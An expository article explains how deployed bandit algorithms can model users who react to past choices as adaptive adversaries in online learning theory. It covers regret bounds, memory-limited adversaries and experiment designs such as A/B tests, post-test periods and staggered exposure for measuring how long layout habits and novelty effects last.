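# Adaptive adversaries as a model of feedback loops in deployed bandit systems

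## Bandit algorithms, regret and users who react

A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options, sees the result of that option only, and uses the result to pick better later. Websites use such algorithms to choose layouts, news articles, advertisements and prices. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has to decide which to play next. Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence (2015), in *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit*, add that the word wrongly suggests a game one loses on average, which is uncommon in applications. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the mathematics to 1933 work on clinical trials, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient while still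 unsure which treatment works.

In the simplest bandit theory, each machine has fixed odds that pulling the lever doesn't change. But visitors to a website get used to a design, their tastes drift towards what the site has shown them, and a discount may turn some of them into lasting customers. The algorithm then learns from people its own earlier choices have changed, which creates a feedback loop. Learning theory models this with an adaptive adversary, an environment whose losses may depend on the algorithm's earlier actions.

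### The bandit protocol

Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, sets out the basic protocol. There is a list of actions, such as five layouts, and a number of rounds T, the horizon. A round is one decision. Results come as losses, numbers from 0 to 1 that measure how badly a round went: for a site that wants clicks, a click is a loss of 0 and no click a loss of 1. (Much of the literature counts rewards instead, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.) Each round goes like this:

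1. The environment fixes a loss for every action.
2. The algorithm picks one action, often with some randomness.
3. The algorithm incurs the loss of that action and sees it. The losses of the other actions stay hidden.

The operator has to choose what counts as a round. It could be a page view, a visit or a whole day.

Step 3 makes this a bandit problem. Someone who puts a dollar into one stock each morning can look up in the evening how every other stock did, so all the losses are visible (full feedback). When a news site shows a visitor one headline, its editors never find out whether that visitor would have clicked on another. Pricing is in between. A customer who buys an app at one price would also have bought it at any lower price, so a sale reveals something about several actions.

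Under bandit feedback, the algorithm has to explore, which means sometimes picking an action that does not look best. Suppose layout A gets a click from its first visitor and layout B gets none from its first. An algorithm that always picks the layout with the best average so far will then show A forever, even if B is three times as good, because A's average never falls to zero and B's stays at zero if nobody sees it again. This problem does not arise with full feedback.

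### Regret when losses do not depend on past actions

An algorithm's total loss is a poor measure of its quality, because some products get few clicks whatever the layout. Regret compares the total with that of the best fixed action, the single action with the lowest total loss over all T rounds:

R(T) = Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a)

Here ℓₜ(a) is the loss of action a in round t, and aₜ is the action the algorithm picked in that round. A made-up example with two layouts and eight visits:

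| Visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Loss of B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Algorithm's pick | A | B | B | A | B | B | B | B | |
| Loss it sees | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The algorithm lost 4 clicks and layout B alone would have lost 3, so the regret is 1 click, or an eighth of a click per visit. The benchmark is the set of alternatives the algorithm is compared with, here only "always A" and "always B". Perfect switching between the two would have lost only 2 clicks, but no algorithm can keep up with that standard without further assumptions.

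The subtraction rests on an assumption that is easy to overlook: the row for B would read the same whatever the algorithm had shown.

In practice the operator sees only the last row of the table. Burtini and colleagues note that regret can in general be computed only in simulations, where the experimenter knows the best action. Theory instead offers a bound on regret, proved in advance. Ideally the bound shows that regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than T. If regret is 0.05 × T, the algorithm keeps falling five clicks behind the best fixed action in every hundred visits, however long it runs. With regret of √T, the average shortfall drops to 1 in 100 after ten thousand rounds and 1 in 1,000 after a million.

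When each action has fixed odds, even a crude method keeps regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, T. It tries each action N times, then stays with the one that has the best average. The trial phase adds at most N rounds' worth of regret per action. An average over N trials is off by about 1/√N, so choosing the wrong action adds about that much regret in each remaining round, or about T/√N in total. The two amounts balance when N is about T^(2/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3), ignoring a logarithmic factor. Slivkins shows that methods that adjust their exploration to the results so far reduce this to about √T. But trial-then-commit fails once the odds can change, because a layout that does well in the trial phase and badly afterwards stays on the page until the end.

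Exp3 (for exploration, exploitation and exponentiation) does not assume fixed odds. It keeps a weight on every action, all equal at first, and in each round draws an action at random with probability proportional to its weight. It sees only the loss of that action, so it divides this loss by the probability of drawing the action and records a loss of 0 for all the others. If layout B had probability 0.2 and the visitor did not click, which is a loss of 1, B gets a loss of 5. The recorded loss is correct on average, because it is 5 one time in five and 0 otherwise, which gives a mean of 1. Each weight then shrinks exponentially with the recorded loss, so bad actions become rare but always keep some probability of being drawn. The random draw provides exploration and also protects the algorithm, because if the choice were predictable, an environment could put a loss of 1 on the chosen action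 in every round.

Slivkins proves that Exp3's expected regret over T rounds with K actions is at most 2√3 × √(TK ln K) + 1, for any table of losses fixed before the first round. The bound grows as √T, a rate that *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) calls nearly optimal, up to a logarithmic term in the number of actions. With five layouts, the bound is about 980 after ten thousand rounds and 9,800 after a million.

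Those are big numbers for a website. If the best and worst of the five layouts differ by 0.3 percentage points in click rate, an algorithm that always showed the worst one would stay within the bound for roughly the first eleven million rounds. The bound is a worst case, and Exp3 may do far better, but operators should calculate the bound with their own numbers before relying on a √T regret guarantee.

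### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

A guarantee that holds for any table of losses also holds when an adversary chooses the table. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a rigged casino whose owner sets the payout of every machine in every round as he pleases, and they use "adversary" for whatever mechanism sets the payouts. The term means that nothing is assumed about how losses arise, so the guarantee also covers losses that depend on weather, fashion, public holidays or customers who like the site. Algorithms designed for this setting have to be cautious, and where the odds are fixed, other algorithms achieve regret that grows only with the logarithm of T.

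An oblivious adversary is an environment whose losses do not depend on the algorithm's past actions. The losses can still change over time, for example when demand jumps in December or a headline goes stale by the evening, as long as they would have changed the same way whatever the algorithm picked. Someone with perfect foresight could therefore write down the loss of every action in every round before round 1. A visitor who clicks on layout B but would have ignored layout A also fits this model, because the loss in a round can depend on the action chosen in that round.

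With an adaptive adversary, nobody can fill in the table ahead of time, because the pick in round 3 may change both rows from round 4 onwards. The simplified pricing example that opens Slivkins's book excludes this effect, because the customer either buys or doesn't and then "leaves forever". Later in the book, he gives four situations where people do not leave forever.

One example is a website whose algorithm adjusts the layout. Users may gradually get used to a new design and become dissatisfied with the old one, perhaps permanently. The old design's loss then rises because the algorithm showed users the new one, even though the old design itself has not changed.

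An algorithm that selects news may attract some readers and drive away others, or it may change what the same readers like to read. Total clicks could be the same in both cases, though the difference would matter a lot to an editor.

In the pricing case, the reaction works in the seller's favour. A discount on a new product brings in many buyers, some of whom grow to like it and tell their friends, so more people are later willing to pay the full price. The discount therefore reduces the loss from charging a high price later. These satisfied customers are the "adversary" in the model, and a seller who judged the discount by that day's profit would miss most of its effect.

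In the last example, a site runs an auction repeatedly, and an algorithm sets the reserve price (the lowest price the seller will accept). Bidders adjust as they become familiar with the algorithm. A lower reserve can save them money, so they have a reason to work against the algorithm, and this is the only one of the four examples where the word "adversary" fits in its usual hostile sense.

Users like these break the assumption behind the eight-visit table. Slivkins describes the possibility that action 2 looks consistently better while the algorithm keeps choosing action 1, but that action 1 might have been better had the algorithm kept choosing action 2. A novelty effect could cause this if users pay more attention to whichever layout is rare. The row for B then records how B would have done as an occasional change from A, so it can't be used to predict how B would do all year. Regret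 computed from such a table is called standard regret, while policy regret is computed from what B would have lost had the site shown it from the start. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call the interpretation of standard regret "ambiguous" for this reason.

### Bandits in use

Large sites have run systems of this type for well over a decade. *Hierarchical Composable Optimization of Web Pages* (Barenboim, Bortnikov and colleagues, 2011) describes a framework at Yahoo in which editors leave some decisions open, such as which layout to use or which stories fill a slot, and algorithms make those decisions by experimenting on live traffic. Parts of the framework were already running at a major internet portal.

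*Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes a layout system at the American retailer Target. The system uses a contextual bandit, which takes facts about the visitor and the product into account when it chooses. It selects seven of 18 recommendation modules for a product page and orders them, and a click on a module counts as success. In a live test of almost two weeks against a fixed order, the click-through rate rose by 4.9% on the web and 2.4% in the app. Most of the web visitors had come from outside the site, for instance from a search engine, and had not logged in, so presumably many of them had little history with the page to react to.

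Rath and colleagues also plot daily regret, which rises at first and flattens after three days. They cannot see what the unshown modules would have earned, so they predict it with a statistical model and label the result a proxy. Their algorithm, LinUCB, assumes that each module's expected reward is a fixed linear function of the context, so the odds are still fixed for any given context. Daily retraining on recent data lets the system follow a change in behaviour, but it does not show whether the system's own choices caused the change.

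*Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) describes the usual arrangement in short-term rentals, in which the bandit proposes a price multiplier and a property manager accepts or overrides it. In production data covering 1,461 nightly episodes, a revenue advantage appeared within about 30 live episodes.

*Dynamic Pricing with Volume Discounts in Online Settings* (2022) describes an online shop that, after an A/B test, extended a pricing algorithm to about 1,200 products, which bring in around half of its turnover. For the four test products, units per basket rose by 33% on average. Customers may simply have been responding to the discount on display, and an ordinary loss table can represent that response. They would be reacting in the adaptive sense if they came back later expecting the discount.

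Not all automated pricing uses a bandit. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the fashion retailer Zalando sets discounts during sales campaigns. One model forecasts demand at each discount level, and an optimiser then computes which discounts to offer. Zalando's customers can also react to past prices, but a bandit regret bound does not cover this system.

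The New York Times publishes over 250 stories a day and can feature 50 to 60 of them on its home page. Zhen Yang, a data scientist at the paper, explains in Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms to curate* (2024) that a contextual bandit often ranks the stories within a section of that page. The prominent features section has permanently used algorithmic programming since spring 2024. Editors feared that less popular stories would get too little exposure, so every story there receives a minimum number of views before the algorithm takes over. This amounts to forced exploration, though the motive was editorial. Higher minimums tend to reduce engagement.

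Another of the paper's rules drops a story for a reader who has seen it several times without clicking. For frequent visitors, this risked what Yang calls a "slot machine" effect, with stories changing too often, so the team began to count views close together as one. The rule makes sense only if the value of showing a story depends on how often the same reader has already seen it. In bandit theory, such a reader is an adaptive adversary, and the view counter is a rough, hand-built model of the adversary's memory, the number of past rounds that can still affect the present loss.

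## How to write users' reactions as an adaptive adversary

An ordinary loss table has one number for each layout on each visit. Once visitors react to what a site showed them earlier, the table needs a separate entry for every history that could have come before, such as four visits with A or four with B. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, write this as one function per round:

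fₜ(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

Here x₁ is the action in round 1, xₜ is the current action, and the value of the function is the loss in round t. The algorithm learns this value only for the sequence of actions it took.

With two layouts, the first function has two entries, the second has four and the eighth has 256. Eight visits therefore require 510 numbers in total, compared with 16 in the ordinary table. Nobody fills in such a table, but it defines exactly "what would have happened" under other choices. If the site had shown B from the start, its total loss would have been f₁(B) + f₂(B, B) + f₃(B, B, B) and so on. That sum has a definite value even if the site never showed B twice in a row.

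### Why a list made in advance can describe a reaction

Arora and colleagues let the adversary prepare the whole list of functions before round 1. This does not limit an environment that reacts during play. Someone who plays chess by post could likewise hand over a book with a reply to every possible sequence of moves, and the opponent would notice no difference. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, state that an adversary can work out all its replies beforehand if it is deterministic and has unlimited computing power.

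The functions fₜ record how users would respond to any sequence of designs, so users don't have to compute them. For example, a visitor who gets used to a design after seeing it three times still responds in a definite way to each sequence. If responses are partly random, we can treat every visitor's random choices as fixed before round 1, or let fₜ be an average loss, such as the probability that a visitor does not click.

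The functions depend on past actions but not on past losses. They still cover a customer who is annoyed about last week's bad recommendation, because the loss the customer is reacting to followed from earlier actions and the envelope. They do not cover reactions to future actions. A shopper who holds off in October because the shop has cut prices every November is reacting to past prices, so the functions cover that case. But if the shop has announced this year's sale, the shopper is reacting to an action that the algorithm has yet to take. To model this, the announcement itself would have to become part of an action.

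Statisticians use the same object to analyze switchback experiments, in which a firm switches a single unit, such as a whole city, back and forth between two treatments. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives every possible path of treatments its own outcome in every period. With four periods, there are 16 paths. The paper treats these outcomes as fixed but unknown and makes no claim about the process behind them. An operator can therefore estimate parts of fₜ by experiment without first choosing a model of user psychology.

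### An example with two layouts

A made-up site has an old layout A and a new layout B. Its users know A well and take three rounds to get used to B:

- A always costs 0.4.
- B costs 0.2 if the site also showed B in each of the previous three rounds.
- Otherwise B costs 0.6.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout shown | A | B | B | B | B | B | A | B | B |
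| Loss | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In round 8, B's loss is high again because a single round of A has broken the users' habit. Real people would probably forget more slowly, but the abrupt rule keeps the arithmetic easy. B's loss is 0.2 higher than A's would have been in each of its first three rounds and 0.2 lower in every later one, so switching to B reduces the total loss if the site keeps it for more than six rounds. An algorithm that never shows B four times in a row can't discover this, because B's loss is 0.6 every time in its data.

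The news and discount cases fit the same notation. For a news site, xₜ can be the topic that leads the page on day t, and fₜ the share of readers who ignore it, given the tastes they formed from earlier pages. For a shop, xₜ can be the price in week t, and fₜ the profit missed at that price (scaled to lie between 0 and 1), given the customers that earlier prices attracted.

### How far back the reaction reaches

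The layout example has memory 3, because nothing before the previous three rounds affects the present loss. In general, an adversary has memory m if replacing all the older actions changes nothing:

fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) = fₜ(x′₁, …, x′ₜ₋ₘ₋₁, xₜ₋ₘ, …, xₜ)

The equation must hold for every choice of the replacement actions, which are marked with a prime. Papers differ in how they count memory. Arora and colleagues leave out the current action, so an oblivious adversary has memory 0. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) includes it, so the same adversary has memory 1 and the layout example would have memory 4.

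Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues arrange adversaries in order of strength, and each class in their list contains the ones before it:

| Adversary | What the present loss can depend on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | The round and the current action | Fewer people click at weekends, whatever the site shows |
| Switching cost | The same, plus a fixed charge if the action has just changed | Regular users have to look for the menu after any redesign |
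| Memory 1 | The current and the previous action, in any way at all | Shoppers compare today's price with yesterday's |
| Memory m | The current action and the m before it | An advertisement wears out if people see it too often in a week |
| Unbounded memory | The whole history | A customer closes an account after one bad experience |

Their example is an investor who holds one stock at a time. If the sums are small, the trades don't move the market, so the market is an oblivious adversary. If the broker charges a commission on each trade, the investor also faces a switching cost. The loss is then ℓₜ(xₜ), plus 1 whenever xₜ differs from xₜ₋₁, where ℓₜ is an ordinary loss that doesn't depend on past actions.

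A switching cost is the same for every change, in either direction. The layout example is different because switching to B increases users' loss for three rounds, while going back to A adds no loss. Delayed results also belong in the memory-m class. If a shop records a sale seven days after the advertisement that led to it, the loss on a given day depends on the action taken a week earlier, even though no customer has changed.

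People's habits fade gradually, so their reactions rarely have a sharp cut-off after m rounds. *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies a user with a hidden state, such as current taste, that each action pushes a little. Old actions keep some influence for ever, so the memory is unbounded. But if the state is stable, their influence shrinks by at least a constant factor per round in the long run, and a finite window gives nearly the same rewards. If an action's influence falls by 10% each round, for example, everything older than 44 rounds accounts for about 1% of the total influence, and an operator loses little by setting m to 44. The approximation fails when an action has a permanent effect, such as leading a customer to close an account.

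### Changes the algorithm causes and changes it does not

The notation separates two kinds of change. A seasonal jump in demand changes the function itself, which the subscript t allows for. When users get used to layout B, the function can stay the same while its earlier arguments change. Much of the literature calls the first kind exogenous and the second endogenous. Both can occur on the same site, and they may look identical on a plot of daily clicks.

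Some bandit work assumes neither. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) studies the news panel on Yahoo's front page and assumes that user visits and click probabilities come from roughly the same distribution throughout. This seems a fair approximation for articles from a pool that editors refresh every hour, since few readers form a habit around one article in an afternoon. It is much harder to accept over a year, because reading such articles for that long may change a reader's interests.

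Much existing work allows rewards to drift. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-Stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2019) let average rewards change any number of times, as long as the total amount of change stays within a budget. An algorithm for this setting has to forget old data at a suitable rate. However, the model assumes that average rewards do not depend on the algorithm's past actions.

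The layout example shows why that assumption matters. An algorithm that occasionally shows B for a single round records a loss of 0.6 each time. It finds no drift, because the losses stay the same until the algorithm changes its own behavior. Now suppose it has somehow settled on B, with a loss of 0.2 per round, and follows the usual advice to check from time to time whether A has improved. One round of A appears to add only 0.2 to the total loss. But it also breaks the habit, so the next three rounds of B each have a loss of 0.6 instead of 0.2. The check therefore adds 1.4 in all, seven times as much as it appears to.

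An operator also can't set the budget for change in advance, because how much the environment drifts depends on the algorithm's choices. If the algorithm repeats the pattern B, B, B, A, the loss that B would have in the next round keeps moving between 0.6 and 0.2, and the total change grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the algorithm never shows B three times in a row, the total change is zero.

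Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020), in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, study rewards that only fall, either because users tire of an action or because its content goes out of date. They cite earlier evidence that leading algorithms for rewards that change independently of use do poorly when use wears an action out. Their algorithm, RAW-UCB, comes close to the best possible regret in both cases without being told which one it faces. The two kinds of change therefore do not always need separate methods, but this result requires that rewards never rise, so it does not cover layout B, which improves with use.

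The same work also has a negative result for the two kinds of decay together. Suppose a topical story will be stale by tonight, while a music playlist loses its appeal only when people play it. Promoting the story first can make sense even if the playlist would do better right now, because the playlist won't lose appeal in the meantime. Whether this is wise depends on how fast listeners will tire of the playlist later, which the algorithm has not yet observed. Seznec and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is a case with two such actions in which it falls at least about T/8 behind the best possible sequence of choices. That is a demanding standard of comparison, but the case is simple, since each action's value changes at most once.

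### Choosing the round and the party that reacts

Memory is a number of rounds, so it depends on how the operator defines a round. *Learning Contextual Bandits in a Non-stationary Environment* (2018) uses a log of 45,811,883 visits to Yahoo's news panel over ten days, or about 4.6 million a day. At that rate, a habit that takes two weeks to form has a memory of about 64 million if each visit is a round, but only 14 if each day is a round.

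Longer rounds leave the algorithm with fewer of them. A year of daily rounds gives a horizon of 365. With two layouts, the Exp3 bound from the previous section is then about 79, or 0.22 per round on a scale from 0 to 1, without any allowance for users who react. The site also has to show everyone the same layout all day. However, each daily loss averages over millions of visits, so it contains very little sampling noise.

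Reactions to a surge price on a ride-hailing platform are much faster. Bojinov and colleagues report that the effect usually fades after an hour or two, depending on the size of the city, and they suggest periods of one to two hours. Two weeks of hourly rounds give a horizon of 336 and a memory of 1 or 2, a much better ratio of memory to horizon than the website's 14 in 365. Changing the unit of a round does not improve the ratio, because a two-week habit takes up the same share of a year whether rounds are days or page views.

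Sometimes the loss takes longer to appear than any convenient round lasts. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and Ciosek (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, look for podcasts that listeners return to over two months. Waiting for the full result delays learning by weeks, but early signs such as the first few plays predict it only roughly. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) trains separate bandit policies at several time scales. Its simulated users' preferences include whether they want to be on the app every week.

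The operator also has to decide whether the adversary represents one user or many. If it is one user, a round is one of that user's visits and a memory of 3 may be plenty. But somebody who visits once a week supplies only 52 rounds a year, too few to learn much from, so practical systems pool their users. In the work on Yahoo's visit log, separate sets of parameters for groups of users did better than one set for everybody. The log contained no user identities, so the groups came from clustering similar visitors, and nobody could follow one person's history.

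If users are pooled so that every page view on the site is a round, someone who returns after a day is separated from their last visit by millions of other people's rounds. The functions fₜ can describe this in principle, because each function can be defined to depend only on the rounds in which that visitor was present. But the memory is again millions of rounds long, because it has to reach back to the visitor's last visit.

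It often makes more sense to treat the whole population as the adversary, and this may be the only option where users affect one another. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that in the general case, one unit's outcome depends on the current and past treatments of all units. For example, users may tell one another about a discount. On a ride-hailing platform, a new fare for some drivers changes what the other drivers do, so firms that run switchback experiments treat the city as a single unit.

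A population rarely sees only one action, though. A site that shows B to 30% of its visitors exposes the public to a mix, and the public gets used to that mix. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines an adversary that suits this case. The adversary responds to the learner's last m policies, meaning the learner's rules for choosing actions, rather than to individual choices. Once the learner has kept the same policy for m episodes, the response stops changing. For a website, an episode might be a day and a policy might be the share of visitors who get B.

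### Comparison with a state model

The obvious alternative is to describe the users by a state. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, each action brings a loss that depends on the current state and then moves the process to a new state, possibly at random. In the layout example, the state can be the number of rounds in a row that the site has just shown B, capped at 3. Showing A brings a loss of 0.4 and resets the count. Showing B brings a loss of 0.6 if the count is below 3 and 0.2 if it is 3, then adds one to the count, up to the cap. A planner who knows these four states can quickly work out the best course of action.

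This description is clearly better for anyone who knows that only the count matters. Someone who knows only that the last m rounds might matter has to treat every possible sequence of them as a separate state, so k actions give k^m states. Two layouts and a memory of 3 rounds give eight states, which is manageable. Five layouts and a memory of 14 days give about 6.1 billion, far more than a learner could visit in the 365 days of a year. Malik and colleagues note that the regret of general-purpose reinforcement learning methods typically grows with the number of states, and Arora and colleagues make the same objection to turning histories into states.

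The trouble comes from treating the states as unrelated. Liu and Jia (2026), in *Bellman-Centric Learning*, also use the last M actions as the state, but they assume that the operator already knows how each history modifies the rewards. Only a limited number of parameters are then unknown, so data from one history help estimate the rewards for all the others. Their examples include advertising fatigue and shoppers' memory of past prices. It is unclear how often an operator knows the pattern that well.

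With a state model, one can also find plans that depend on the state, such as alternating two music genres so that listeners tire of neither. The adversary model allows such plans too, but the usual guarantees compare the algorithm only with fixed actions. The adversary model lets fₜ change from round to round, whereas a standard Markov decision process keeps the same rules throughout. If a site's users form habits and also behave differently at Christmas, the process would need to include the time of year in its states.

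### Environments that no user population resembles

The adversary model is useful because it requires the operator to assume little about users' behaviour. It treats habit, boredom and word of mouth as functions of past actions, so the operator mainly has to judge how long their effects last. Bojinov and colleagues defend their experiments on similar grounds, arguing that methods that assume a particular model of behaviour are precise if the model is right and probably biased if it is wrong. This is a strong argument for a site whose staff can't say why users respond as they do.

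But the model is far too broad. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that copies every calculation of the Exp3 algorithm and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 will choose it, so an action gets worse as soon as Exp3 becomes more likely to choose it. Newspaper readers don't behave this way, but a guarantee for all adaptive adversaries has to hold against this one too.

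Limiting the memory does not remove all such cases. Malik and colleagues construct an environment with two actions that works like a combination lock. The loss is 1 in every round unless the algorithm has just played one secret sequence, in which case the loss is 0. The rule never changes and the memory is finite, but finding a sequence of 30 actions can take about a billion rounds. Seznec and colleagues conclude that real environments are rarely adversarial and that algorithms built for the worst case are too cautious to use in practice.

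One can accept the complaint and keep the notation, because it is easy to restrict fₜ further. Malik and colleagues require the function to be the same in every round and to depend only on how often the current action occurred in the last m rounds. This rules out the lock, because the order of actions no longer matters. They find this assumption plausible for recommendations, because people forget what they saw long ago. It also fits the layout example. With their way of counting, B's loss is 0.2 if it was used in all of the last four rounds and 0.6 otherwise.

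*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) instead limits the size of the reaction. Users may remember everything, but over any n rounds, the amounts by which different histories can shift the expected loss must add up to no more than a constant times √n. In the layout example, history shifts B's loss by 0.4 in every round from the fourth onwards, so the sum grows in proportion to n and eventually exceeds any such limit. The condition suits users whose reactions weaken over time, but it excludes users whose habits keep shifting the loss by the same amount.

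## How to measure whether users react, and for how long

A site can measure whether users' reactions weaken or persist. The usual tool is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to see either layout A or layout B for a few weeks. Because the assignment is random, a difference in clicks between the groups comes from the layouts. That difference could come from the layout users see today or from what they got used to in earlier weeks, and only the second bears on the memory m. To separate the two, the operator needs groups of users who see the same layout today but saw different ones before.

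The made-up site from the previous section, whose users take three rounds to get used to layout B, shows the idea. Suppose a round is a day, users react only to the pages they have seen themselves, and the site divides them into four groups. Their daily losses are:

| Group | Days 1–3 | Day 4 | Days 5–7 | Day 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A throughout | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B throughout | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
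| A, then B from day 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B, then A from day 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A three-day A/B test of the top two groups would favor A, which is the wrong choice for any site that will keep its layout for more than a week.

### New users and days since first exposure

The easiest check is to take an existing A/B test and compare the results for new and returning users. If returning users do worse on B than on A and new users don't, old habits are a plausible reason, since new users have none. But new users differ from returning ones in other ways too. Many arrive from a search engine to look up one thing, and they might have preferred B anyway. People who delete their cookies (the small files a site uses to recognise a browser) also count as new, although they know the old page well. At best, this comparison suggests that m is above zero, but it can't show whether a habit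 lasts three days or three months.

The operator learns more by plotting the effect of B against the number of days since each user first saw it. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues describe two typical shapes from their work at Microsoft in *Novelty and Primacy* (2021). With a novelty effect, people use something because it is new, and the effect wears off. With a primacy effect, use grows as people adopt the change, as with layout B. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) warns that in such cases companies can make the wrong decision by judging a lasting change on a short test.

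One of the Microsoft tests replaced the Outlook.com button at the top of the msn.com home page with a button that opened the Mail app. Clicks rose by 28% on that button, 27% on the one next to it, and 4.7% on the whole page. The extra clicks on the button then shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people kept clicking it because they expected Outlook, and clicked the one next to it to see whether that had changed too. Microsoft stopped the test midway to avoid annoying users. A bandit algorithm that counted clicks as success would have sent more traffic to the confusing button during those first days.

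If nothing else changes, such a curve also gives a lower bound on the memory. With a memory of m days, the loss stays constant once users have had B for more than m days. So if the loss still changes between day 20 and day 21, the memory is at least 20 days.

These curves are easy to misread, though. Only people who visit often reach 20 days of exposure, so the right-hand end of the plot describes a small and unusually loyal group. Its margin of error is also wide. In the msn.com test, the confidence interval for the first day of exposure overlapped with those for almost all the other days, even though the plot seemed to show a decline. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore follow the same users over time and calculate

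δₜ = (Bₜ − B₁) − (Aₜ − A₁)

where Bₜ is the average result in period t of the users who have B, and Aₜ is the average for those who have A. Subtracting the change in the A group removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a public holiday. Applied to the msn.com data, this detected the decline clearly (p = 0.0083).

The formula does not remove the effect of a holiday that affects B more than A. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes a LinkedIn system that looks for steady daily trends in test results. It reports that results from tests started on a weekend often look just like novelty effects. Big changes are among the most likely to cause real novelty effects, because people explore them in the first few days.

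A trend can also appear without any learning. In another Microsoft test, with about 300,000 users in each group, an application showed a special page the first time people opened it after an update. Views of the regular page fell by 5.07% in the first three days and by 3.11% in the first week. By the third week the difference was 1.23% and no longer statistically significant. Sadeghi and colleagues present this as user learning. But the special page replaced the regular page only once, so the effect would have faded in much the same way if users had learned nothing.

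### Giving both groups the same page afterwards

The Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied whether people learn to ignore or notice search ads depending on the ads they have seen. A long A/B test was not enough to measure this, because the direct effect of showing different ads was much larger than the change in people's habits and kept shifting with the seasons and with updates to other parts of the system. They found it basically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model.

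Their solution was to give both groups the same treatment for a period after the test. Any remaining difference must then come from what the groups saw before. In the notation of the previous section, this compares f(B, …, B, A) with f(A, …, A, A), and the time until the difference disappears estimates m. A difference too small to detect may still remain.

The result depends on which treatment both groups get during the common period. In the four-group table, users who return from B to A have the same loss as users who never left A, so giving both groups A would reveal no reaction. If both groups get B instead, their losses differ by 0.4 for three days and then not at all, which gives the correct memory of 3. An operator with enough traffic should therefore split each group again and give A to one part and B to the other.

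The main drawback is that there are no results until the test is over, and Google's tests usually ran for about three months. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added a second experiment that runs at the same time. Every day they draw a fresh random set of users from a large pool that normally gets the old version, and show them the new version for that day only. These users have almost no experience of it, so the difference between them and users who have had the new version from the start is the effect of experience up to that day. On the made-up site, the fresh users would lose 0.6 every day, while the long-term group's loss would drop from 0.6 to 0.2 on day 4.

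Google applied this to ten changes in the number and ranking of its ads. Each time, users' willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at about the same speed for all ten changes. Users who saw better ads became more willing to click. Based on such tests, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both the business and users.

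These results are more than ten years old and concern ads. Changes to the user interface were much harder to predict. The curves are also averages over many people, so they cannot show whether everyone clicked a little less or a few people stopped clicking on ads altogether. The difference matters to an operator because those few people may never start again.

### Staggered exposure

Starting groups on different days also lets you compare people with different histories on the same day. In the table, the groups "B throughout" and "A, then B from day 5" both have layout B on day 5, but only the first is used to it. Anything else that happens that day affects both groups. A larger version starts a new group on B in each period, so that every period has one group with no experience of B and others with one, two or more periods of it. If the memory is m days, any two groups that started B more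 than m days ago should give the same results.

Each added group makes all the groups smaller, which increases the variance of the staggered estimate. Suppose there are n users in k equal groups, σ² is the variance of one user's result in a period, and ρ is the correlation between the same user's results in two periods. Sadeghi and colleagues show that the staggered estimate has a variance of 2kσ²/n, compared with 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n for their two-group formula. With 14 groups and a correlation of 0.5, the staggered estimate has seven times the variance of the two-group estimate.

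In the paper's simulation of a two-week test, an artificial effect faded at a rate of one third per day. The two-group method estimated the rate at 0.339, with a standard error of 0.052. The staggered method estimated it at 0.581, with a standard error of 2.107, so its estimate is close to useless for choosing m. But the artificial effect did not vary with the calendar, and protection against calendar effects is the main reason for staggering. Operators who expect a strong Christmas effect still have a reason to stagger despite the lower precision, perhaps with only two or three starting dates.

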